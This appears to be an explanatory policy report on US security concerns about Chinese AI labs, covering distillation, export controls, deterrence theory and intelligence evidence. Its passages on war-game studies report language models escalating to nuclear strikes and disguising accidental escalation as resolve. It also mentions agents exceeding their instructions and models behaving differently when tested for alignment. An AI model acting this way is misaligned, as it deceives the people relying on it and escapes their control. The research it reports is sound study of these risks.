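# How US concern about Chinese AI labs shapes national security policy

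## Why does Washington treat Chinese AI companies as a security question?

Since early 2025 the United States government has treated a handful of Chinese artificial intelligence companies as a national security problem. Officials have accused them of copying American models, ordered one company's products off federal computers, and tightened the rules on the chips all of them need. Most of what these companies sell is ordinary commercial software, such as chatbots, coding assistants and customer service tools. The official case for worrying about them anyway starts from two judgements US intelligence agencies published in March 2026, that AI is a "defining technology for the 21st century" and that China is "the most capable competitor" to the United States in it (summarised in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026).

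To conclude from those judgements that a chatbot company is dangerous, one must also assume that the Chinese state can use whatever a Chinese company can build. American officials tend to accept this assumption. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that when the Department of Homeland Security acted against the company DeepSeek in 2026, it cited Chinese laws that give the government wide latitude to obtain data from domestic companies. A government that can demand data can't necessarily direct research, though, and much of the later argument depends on how much power Beijing has to do so.

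### The companies and what they make

"Chinese labs" here means the Chinese companies that build the country's most capable AI models. Six come up repeatedly, and *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint warning to American industry from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names them all. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, triggered the US concern. In Homeland Security News Wire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations recalls that DeepSeek's January 2025 model, R1, briefly sent US stock markets down because investors and officials took it as a sign that China was catching up. Moonshot AI, from Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes Qwen. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, makes GLM. MiniMax and StepFun,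 both from Shanghai, make M2 and Step 4 respectively.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts little by little until the program's output is useful. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 on its index of general ability, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Kimi K3 at 57, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. That put K3 at or just behind the frontier that month, though a model with the same score a year later might be far behind it.

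Training and running such models takes compute, the processing power that advanced chips supply. Developers run many thousands of these chips for weeks or months to train a single large model, and then need more of them to serve its users. Compute matters to governments because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but not an idea about how to train a model. Governments can restrict access to compute through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring chips, equipment or technology to foreign buyers.

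A company with a trained model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or an API (an interface that lets other programs send the model questions and receive answers), as the leading American companies mostly do. It can also publish the weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026), written when Moonshot was about to release K3 this way, says developers can then download, modify and host the model themselves. Moonshot called K3 the world's largest open-weight system, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

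Publishing a model's weights eases one concern for American security officials but raises others. A US firm that runs a Chinese model on its own machines doesn't have to send its questions to China, as it would if it used the Chinese company's app. But the Chinese company can't withdraw the model, see who is using it, or stop users from retraining it to remove its refusals.

The last basic term is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, including the written-out reasoning if it is available, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's skill without its developer having to work out how to produce that skill from scratch. NSA, CISA and FBI call the technique legitimate and useful in itself,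 but they accuse the six labs of using it at industrial scale on American models, against the owners' terms of use and through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. Beijing dismisses the accusation.

### Why the same model can serve a call centre, a hacker and an army

The agencies' account of Alibaba shows why civilian and military AI are hard to separate. They write that in late 2025 the company distilled American models to improve its own models' software engineering and customer-service dialogue. Customer service has little obvious military purpose, but it draws on much the same abilities as software engineering.

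The abilities that make an AI model useful in customer service can also help someone break into a company's network or help a military staff analyze reports. When a customer writes that a parcel never came, the model reads the message, checks the order database, chooses between a refund and a replacement, and writes a reply. For an attacker, it can read the code behind a login page, write a short program to test for a possible flaw, and use the error message to try again. For a military staff, it might read several hundred patrol and drone reports overnight, match the ones that describe the same vehicle, and draft a list for an officer to check. In each case the model reads, plans, uses a tool and corrects its mistakes, so improving it at one job will often improve it at the others, though not always or equally.

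Governments have long dealt with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A precision lathe, for example, can make parts for pumps or missiles, but its buyer has to install it somewhere, and an inspector can visit. By contrast, a user can switch a general-purpose AI model from one use to another by changing its instructions.

Staff officers need a commercial model to be connected to their own data and command systems, and they need enough confidence in it to act on its output, so a good model doesn't necessarily give a country a good army. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, argues in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. If he is right, public test rankings of Chinese and American models are a poor guide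 to the military balance, whichever country ranks higher.

### Four terms from the study of war and peace

When people argue about how a rival's AI might affect relations between states, they use terms that strategists developed for other weapons, mostly nuclear ones.

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to build up arms quickly. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union both kept nuclear missiles on submarines that the other side could not reliably find. Neither could hope to disarm the other in a surprise attack, so neither gained much by launching one. (Chinese and American diplomats now also speak of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", as in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They seem to mean something looser, roughly that relations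 should stay steady.)

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures make another less secure and lead it to respond in kind. This can happen even when neither side is lying about its motives. Before 1914, Germany built a large battle fleet, which its leaders described as protection for German trade and a guard against British pressure. Britain, which imported much of its food by sea, saw the fleet as a threat to its survival and built more battleships. Both countries ended up with bigger navies but less confidence in their security.

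Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making the expected consequences too severe. The United States kept a garrison in West Berlin so that an attack on the city would also be an attack on the United States, even though the garrison was far too small to hold off the Soviet army.

Preventive action is an attack or sabotage meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. Iraq had no nuclear weapon, but the Israeli government feared the reactor would help it build one in later years. A state that expects to fall behind has a motive for such an attack that a state confident of its position lacks.

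### Who acts in Washington

No single office runs policy on the Chinese labs. The intelligence community, a group of agencies that includes the CIA, judges the threat. Its main public statement is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. The report, which Congress requires by law, deals primarily with threats in the coming year, so it is a weak source for claims about AI in 2035. The National Security Agency (NSA), also part of the intelligence community, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It co-wrote the September 2026 warning about distillation.

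The Department of Homeland Security looks after the civilian side of government, largely through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence each issued a separate order against DeepSeek, according to *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The civilian order reaches further than the others because it also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek's models.

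The Commerce Department writes and enforces the export controls on chips and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology. Its latest rules, of 16 November 2026, restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Treasury and the State Department helped draft these rules. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI tests AI models, including Chinese ones, but has no power to ban anything.

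The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI and regulates its own suppliers. It keeps a list of companies it considers tied to the Chinese military, and in January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to speed up its own use of AI. One of its agencies, the Defense Information Systems Agency, banned DeepSeek in January 2025, within weeks of R1's release, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

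Members of Congress have raised security concerns about Chinese AI in both bills and hearings. On 7 February 2025, two House members, one from each party, introduced a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) compares the concerns behind such measures to earlier ones about Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. In the summer of 2026, two House committees held hearings on spying. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. The Select Committee on China heard more mixed views, with warnings about decades of theft alongside cautions against broad anti-China measures, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic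 espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026).

The White House tries to set the direction of policy. Its science and technology office has accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, of extracting knowledge from American models on a large scale. The president also deals with Xi Jinping in person, and this summit diplomacy is in tension with the restrictions his departments write. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and his officials have adopted the term in their statements, but researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields.

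### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's government publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department issues broad controls on advanced chips for China |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 17 July 2026 | Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3 |
| 8 September 2026 | NSA, CISA and the FBI publish their advisory on distillation |
| 19 October 2026 | Homeland Security makes public its order against DeepSeek, in force since the summer |
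| 19 November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Shenzhen |

### Three different worries

"The threat from Chinese AI," which American officials often discuss as a single threat, covers at least three, and someone could reasonably take one of them seriously without being worried about another.

One worry is what the Chinese state could do with AI. The March 2026 assessment records that AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts, and Tulsi Gabbard, who presented it as Director of National Intelligence, told lawmakers that AI would likely accelerate threats in cyberspace, as IANS's *Global rivalry, AI, and missiles reshape threat landscape* reported. The worry includes espionage, because DeepSeek's own servers are in China and store what foreign users type. It depends on Beijing's intentions and on the competence of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces,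 and would remain even if the labs never published another model. Some known links between the labs and the PLA are fairly mundane. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found DeepSeek in the PLA's effort to modernise its healthcare.

A second worry is that anyone could misuse Chinese models, largely regardless of Beijing's intentions. A ransomware gang with no connection to China could download an open-weight model, strip out its refusals and use it to look for flaws in a hospital's network, as easily in China as in the United States. The problem isn't unique to Chinese models. OpenAI has also published open-weight models, including GPT-oss-20b, which appears in the agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled. Chinese models stand out because Chinese labs have been more willing to publish the weights of very capable models.

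Washington also fears losing its technological lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that in September 2026 Trump put that lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and said he meant to keep it. Losing it could mean fewer sales and less influence abroad, as well as a smaller military advantage. All of this could happen through fair competition, without theft or any hostile act. Beijing's usual objection to "overstretching of the concept of national security", which KSAT quotes from the Foreign Ministry, is therefore strongest here. Supporters of the American position would answer that a lead in such a general technology is hard to split into commercial and military parts.

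The agencies' distillation advisory combines two of these concerns. It objects that copying lets Chinese labs close the gap without the same investment in research. It also warns, in a passage summarised in The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*, that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities for use against the United States and its allies. Both may be true, but a policy that helps with one concern can do nothing for another. Limits on chips may slow the training of the next Chinese model without affecting copies of existing ones. Removing DeepSeek from federal computers protects what civil servants type but doesn't stop ransomware gangs from using it. In October 2026 Beijing proposed its own restrictions on exporting certain advanced models. If those came to cover open weights, they might keep the strongest Chinese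 systems away from foreign criminals, though the PLA would still have them.

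## How could one power's use of advanced AI destabilise relations between states?

Even if the PLA had better AI than any other army, war would still require somebody to order an attack, or to take a smaller step that the other side mistook for the start of one. Scholars of war have described several ways a new technology can push governments towards such a decision. Most of these ideas are older than AI, and they apply as much to an American breakthrough that alarms Beijing as to a Chinese one that alarms Washington.

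### A shift in power can tempt the declining side to attack

Wars destroy some of what the two sides are fighting over, so in principle there is always a peaceful division that would leave both better off. Governments sometimes fight anyway, even when each knows the other's strength. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, attributes many of these wars to promises that nobody can enforce. A state that is weak now but expects to grow strong can offer its rival concessions to avoid war, but it can't bind itself to keep making them once it is strong, because no court has the power to hold it to its promise. The rival foresees this and may attack while it still has the better chance of winning.

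An example with invented numbers shows how much the decision to fight depends on the damage a war would do. Two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefit at 0.9 of this year's. Holding all of it forever is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the declining state fought today, it would win with probability 0.7. The winner would keep everything, and each side would suffer damage worth d. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − d, or 7 − d, to the declining state.

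If the declining state waits, the most it can get this year is the whole stake, worth 1. The balance then shifts, and its chance of winning a war drops to q. If the rising state can then dictate terms, it only has to offer what the declining state could get by fighting, which is 10q − d, or nothing if that figure is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10q − d) today. With d at 1, fighting now is worth 6, which beats waiting if q will fall below about 0.66, so a drop from 0.7 to 0.65 would be enough.

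Powell's own model is more favourable to the declining state, because that state still makes the offers after the shift. It has to offer the rising state only what that state could gain by fighting, so it keeps 10q + d. With d at 1, the declining state does better to attack at once only if q will fall below about 0.46. The table gives this threshold for q.

| Cost of war to each side (d) | If the rising state dictates terms later | If the declining state makes the offers later |
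|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.62 | never |
| 6 or more | never | never |

Nuclear-armed states are normally well past the last row of the table, because no disputed island or market is worth losing several cities. But leaders have to guess how likely retaliation is. Suppose a nuclear reply would do 100 units of damage. If a leader puts the chance of it at one in ten, the expected damage is 10, and no loss of position makes an attack worthwhile. If the leader puts the chance at one in a hundred, the expected damage is 1, which is back in the top row. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a rising power well against invasion but less reliably against limited attacks, such as the sabotage of its data centres, which some strategists now propose as a deterrent.

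AI could give a state a motive for preventive attack only if it shifted power quickly and by a large amount, and the declining state saw the shift coming. Nobody knows how to estimate a state's chance of winning a war from an AI model's score on a coding test. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might fight to secure the advantages of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people) or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI summed up their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. A government that expects AI to spread slowly through its rival's economy and army, as electricity did, has no reason to fear that its chance to act is running out.

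Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro object to the theory itself. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises their argument that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to invest in arms, to which rivals can respond. If rivals can see the investment clearly, they will threaten war to stop it, and the investor, knowing this, will hold back. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about what the other side is building. Their main case is the Iraq war of 2003, which the Bush administration fought over a nuclear programme that didn't exist. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* treats the argument as a reason to worry less about an American preventive war against China.

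That reassurance applies only partly to AI. Both countries are investing openly and neither has held back, which suggests that neither currently takes the threat of preventive war seriously. But how much power the investment will bring is still highly uncertain, as is what each side has built but not released.

### Better sensing could expose the weapons meant to retaliate

War is so dangerous for an attacker because the other side has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive a first attack and retaliate. Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, called a secure second strike "the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence". Luisa Rodriguez reproduces Lalwani's list of three ways to defeat one: destroying the whole arsenal at once, disabling the networks that carry the order to launch, or building better missile defences.

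AI affects the first of these most directly, because submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive mainly by hiding. Satellites, drones and undersea microphones collect far more data than analysts can examine. A trained model can search all of it for a shape under camouflage netting, compare that shape with earlier movements, direct another sensor to look again and, if each of these steps works, pass the position to a missile crew before the truck drives off.

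Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a power with a large lead in AI might be able to disarm a rival without suffering devastating retaliation. The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made an earlier version of this argument in 2006. They concluded that an attack on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail, but that a surprise attack at peacetime alert levels would have a reasonable chance of success.

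Powell's paper also covers the case where striking first improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee victory. If war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, no peaceful division satisfies both once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when it is struck first. If war would destroy half or more, no first-strike advantage is large enough to rule out a peaceful division. The ability to remove the other side's missiles would be dangerous because an attack would then both improve the attacker's odds and spare it most of the damage.

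The attacker needs to be almost perfect, however. If it has a 0.95 probability of finding and destroying each of a hundred hidden launchers, five survive on average, and the chance that none does is about 0.6 per cent. Even at 0.99 per launcher, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent. Real failures would also tend to occur together, since a decoy that fools the image-recognition model once will probably fool it everywhere. Because the military cannot rehearse the whole operation against the real target, a president would find it hard to trust the system.

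The defender can also adapt by adding launchers, decoys and new routes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, accepts this but argues that existing deterrents offer only temporary protection, and that a state without a comparable AI base won't adapt fast enough. The essay assumes that AI will speed up weapons development enormously, and much of its disagreement with more sceptical strategists is about that assumption. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also debate whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors access to destructive tools.

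China could fear a disarming strike without believing it would work. The Arms Control Association reports that Beijing is improving its early warning, its rapid response and the survivability of its nuclear forces. The Pentagon goes further and claims that China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let it launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the first enemy warhead exploded. In December 2024 China test-launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, which showed that it can fire rapidly from silos. If the Pentagon is right, China is making its missiles harder to destroy on the ground, but its leaders would have only minutes to decide whether to launch them.

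### Faster decisions leave less time to catch mistakes

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack would probably involve more, and reported a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

AI could make an error like that harder to stop. A model might flag an attack, and a second program might rank the possible responses. The officer in charge knows that the other side's systems work just as fast, so he thinks he has no time to check. If the software has been right many times before, he may also have got out of the habit of doubting it. He would then exercise little judgement of his own, even though no machine has the authority to launch.

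Horowitz (2026) argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that make escalation at machine speed more probable. A state that trusts its submarines to survive a first strike has more time to confirm a warning of attack before responding.

AI's speed can also give leaders more time, since a program that does an hour's analysis in a minute leaves the president the other fifty-nine minutes to think. A good program might also have recognised that the 1983 Soviet false alarm was caused by sunlight on clouds. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) revisits its authors' earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) points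 to the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Xi and Biden that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. Software that shapes what people see before they make that judgment is a harder problem.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) used simulations to study how language models might act in a crisis. In each run, a single model controlled eight fictional nations for fourteen simulated days. Each day every nation chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The study tested five models, now long obsolete, in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

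None of the five models showed a statistically significant fall in escalation over the fortnight. GPT-3.5 was the most volatile, and its average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in a scenario that began without any conflict. Nuclear strikes made up at most 0.21 per cent of actions for the four safety-trained models, and two of them, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, never launched one. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without that training, chose nuclear strikes about 7 per cent of the time. Rivera and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

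In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

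At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Players reached all-out strategic war three times, though in two of those cases a rule that simulated accidents had raised a lesser move to that level. Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the setting. It rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a deadline.

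Payne's games led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI, which Panda and Reddie (2026) call alarming in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. But each turn, Payne's rules gave territory to the side that had escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and a side with enough territory won the game. A player who wanted to win therefore had good reason to escalate, and doing so caused no real destruction. Payne's deadlines also reveal little about hurried decisions, because they limited the number of turns left in the game, not the time a model had to think. They are more like Powell's closing window, where a side gambles now because it expects to lose later. Even there, some scenarios included a statement that the opportunity might not come again, so it is unsurprising that the models repeated the phrase in their reasoning.

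Results can depend on how the game is designed. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between two nuclear-armed AI players with a long border dispute. The two earlier studies had led them to expect escalation, but at first there was no war. They then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons to raise the stakes. Their title implies that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from.

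These experiments are weak evidence about how governments would act, because a president is also influenced by generals, allies, voters, family and the memory of photographs of Hiroshima. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave a US-China crisis to national security experts and to language models and found the models significantly more aggressive. Models may also behave differently in a test than in use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) states this problem in its title. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid a related problem by telling their models that their actions would have real-world consequences. The experiments are better evidence about the advice a staff officer might get from a model. They show that this advice can change sharply with the wording of the scenario, which is a good reason to test any such tool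 before a crisis.

### A cyber operation is easy to misread

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Pentagon computer systems. Officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two Californian teenagers and an Israeli who had mentored them.

A defender who finds an intruder in a network often cannot tell from the code who sent it or what the sender wants. Attackers route their traffic through other countries and can plant false clues. The malware that hit the 2018 Winter Olympics contained false clues pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Intent is hard to judge because someone who has broken into a military communications network to read messages can often use the same access to shut it down. If that network also carries nuclear orders, ordinary spying can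 look like preparation for a disarming strike.

AI makes both judgements harder. It lets one team run many more intrusions at once, so more of them will coincide with a crisis. A model can rewrite its code for each target and imitate another group's habits, which removes some of the evidence that investigators rely on. An AI agent, meaning a program that carries out a series of steps by itself, may also go beyond its instructions and enter a system its operators never meant to touch. The operators would know it was a mistake, but the victim would see only the intrusion. Payne built the same asymmetry into his game: when an accident made a move more violent than intended, only the side that made the move learned that it hadn't been deliberate. Some of the models tried to pass off their own accidents as resolve, which suggests that players cope poorly with this asymmetry.

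States have been breaking into each other's networks for decades, and no known intrusion has started a war between major powers. Governments usually respond with indictments, sanctions or intrusions of their own. Uncertainty about who was responsible may even help, because it gives leaders a defensible reason to wait. AI also helps defenders read unfamiliar code and compare it with past attacks. Intrusions are therefore dangerous in a fairly narrow set of circumstances, when they affect warning or command systems during a crisis and leaders already expect an attack. How many people can carry out such an intrusion depends partly on how capable freely available models are.

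### Misjudging a rival's progress can feed an arms race

In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. President Kennedy took office in 1961 and sped up American missile production. Later that year, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for this shortfall.

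Robert Jervis's "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) is the standard account of how one state's efforts to protect itself can make others feel threatened. Jervis argued that this dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and when neither side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI clearly meets the second condition. A data centre that trains customer-service models looks the same in satellite images as one that trains models for cyber attacks, and the same data centre may do both. It is much less clear whether AI favours the attacker, and the answer may differ between cyber operations, locating an enemy's missiles and war at sea.

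Escalation can start with a sincere mistake. Officials in one country see a strong test result from a rival's model and assume that the rival has better models in secret. They speed up their own programme, tighten secrecy and restrict what the rival can buy. The rival's officials see a government that is racing and hiding its work, and they do the same. Fear leads each side to act in ways that provide some of the evidence for the other's fear. The papers from Perry World House and RAND consider whether the period before AGI, when nobody knows how close anyone is to building it, might be riskier than the race itself.

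Chinese labs often publish their models' weights, which weakens this argument somewhat. American researchers can download an open-weight model and measure what it does, which nobody could do with a Soviet missile. They can't examine models the labs have kept back or the PLA's software in the same way, or measure the skill of the people who use that software. Overestimates and underestimates are both most likely in these areas. Underestimates are also dangerous if they lead a government into a confrontation it expects to win.

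Accurate knowledge doesn't always calm relations between states. Jervis's spiral requires two states that would leave each other alone if they felt safe. Powell uses the 1930s to show what happens when one of them wouldn't. British leaders were unsure for years how much Hitler wanted, and kept making concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly confident that no concession they could accept would be enough, and war came closer as their uncertainty fell. With better measurements of Chinese AI, Washington would know how large the gap is, but would learn much less about what Beijing means to do with the technology. American officials depend on their intelligence agencies for that.

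## What do US agencies say China is doing with AI, and how good is the evidence?

Intelligence analysts distinguish what a foreign government could do from what it intends to do. A country can own enough landing craft to invade an island, for example, without planning to invade. Analysts usually find capabilities easier to judge, because missiles, ships and data centres leave traces and anyone can test a published AI model. Intentions are harder to judge because only a few leaders know them, and those leaders may disagree or change their minds.

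### How analysts express doubt

Analysts at US agencies also have to tell readers how sure they are, and they do this in two ways. The first is to use a likelihood word. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the agencies' rulebook for analytic writing, gives each of these words a range of probabilities.

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
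| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probably | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certainly | 95–99% |

The second is a confidence level (high, moderate or low), which describes the quality of the evidence behind the judgement. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can have high confidence that it has an even chance of landing heads. An analyst relying on a single informant with a mixed record might call a secret weapons programme likely, but with low confidence.

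The agencies used one of these words in their September 2026 advisory on distillation, writing that Chinese labs had copied American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. If they meant "likely" in the directive's sense, they saw a 20 to 45 per cent chance that Beijing did not know. Saying that Beijing was aware of the copying is also a much weaker claim than saying that it ordered it.

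The public version of an intelligence assessment leaves out sources, because quoting an intercepted call would warn the speaker to change phones. It can also leave out doubts. In October 2002 the CIA published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, based on a secret estimate. Analysts had written "we judge" in the estimate when they said that Iraq had continued its weapons programmes, but the CIA presented this as fact in the public paper. It also didn't name the agencies that disagreed about what some aluminium tubes were for. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised both changes in 2004, by which time inspectors had found no stockpiles in Iraq.

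The 2026 threat assessment offers policymakers more information in a classified setting, so readers of the public text alone can't tell how strong the evidence behind its flat statements is.

### The March 2026 assessment

ODNI's report is more than thirty pages long, and its section on AI is about 360 words. Only two sentences in that section describe China's own effort. The agencies call China the most capable competitor and write that it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. They also write that China is using its talent pool, data, government money and foreign partnerships to spread AI at home and abroad. The rest of the section covers AI in general and advanced chips.

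Public sources support both sentences. China's government published its 2030 goal in 2017, and RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, describes the investment funds, subsidised compute and state-backed laboratories behind it. But much of the goal is commercial. According to RAND, Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries. Chinese leaders also want AI to strengthen their armed forces. We can therefore infer something from this goal about how much China will spend, but little about whether it means to use the technology against anybody.

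The agencies call AI's influence on targeting in recent conflicts a significant shift in modern warfare, but they don't name the armies involved. Israel has used AI to help select targets in Gaza, and Russia and Ukraine have put it in drones. China hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The agencies' statement is good evidence that AI can be useful to an army, but it doesn't show how well the PLA would use it.

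The agencies write that people must keep control of the machines and of how AI is used. This is more advice than assessment, and it applies to American weapons as much as to Chinese ones. Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, went a little further, warning the House Intelligence Committee of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people".

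The section leaves out much of what American politicians fear about Chinese AI. In it, the agencies don't name any Chinese lab, estimate the size of the American lead, predict superintelligence, or claim that the PLA has a working system built on a commercial model. They are more precise elsewhere in the report. They expect the number of foreign missiles that threaten the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they judge that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. They write that the PLA is "probably" making steady but uneven progress on the forces it would need for such a war. The two sentences on China's AI contain no words indicating likelihood, so readers can't tell how sure the agencies are.

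Press accounts can add claims that the agencies didn't make. As an example of AI in cybercrime, Gabbard told lawmakers that attackers in August 2025 had used an AI tool to extort health services, governments and religious institutions. Defense One, reporting on her Senate testimony, called this a China-run operation. In her statement to the House a day later, Gabbard mentioned only "cyber actors". The victims closely match those in a case Anthropic published in August 2025, when it reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to extort at least 17 organisations. Anthropic did not attribute that case to China.

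### The 2025 edition, the critics and the Pentagon

The agencies were more specific about the PLA in their March 2025 assessment, where they wrote that it probably planned to use large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to produce fake news, imitate people online and support attacks on networks. They also wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The 2026 edition keeps the 2030 aim without the "almost certainly", and drops the claim about the PLA's plans.

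The agencies may have lost confidence in that claim, but the omission also fits a political change that Defense One describes. In 2024, intelligence officials warned Congress at length about AI in election interference and propaganda. By 2026 the subject had almost disappeared from both the report and the hearing, after the Trump administration had dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation. Gabbard told the House committee that the assessment follows the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy. A threat's absence from the 2026 edition is therefore weak evidence that the threat has receded.

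In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) approve of how the agencies treat AI but object to the report's hedging on specific cyber operations already under way and on the most likely course of a Taiwan crisis. Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which favours a hard line on China. Their praise for the AI section is weaker evidence of its accuracy because the section is only 360 words long and so general that it would be hard to get wrong.

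The December 2025 edition of the Pentagon's annual report on China's military says the PLA wants AI for uncrewed vehicles, analysing surveillance data, advising commanders and cyber operations. It also says Chinese companies have narrowed the gap with American language models. Most of this concerns research, investment and aims. PLA writers call the goal "intelligentised" warfare, which an army can pursue for years before a brigade can rely on the results. Beijing rejects the Pentagon's report every year as a distortion of its intentions.

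### What PLA buyers have asked for

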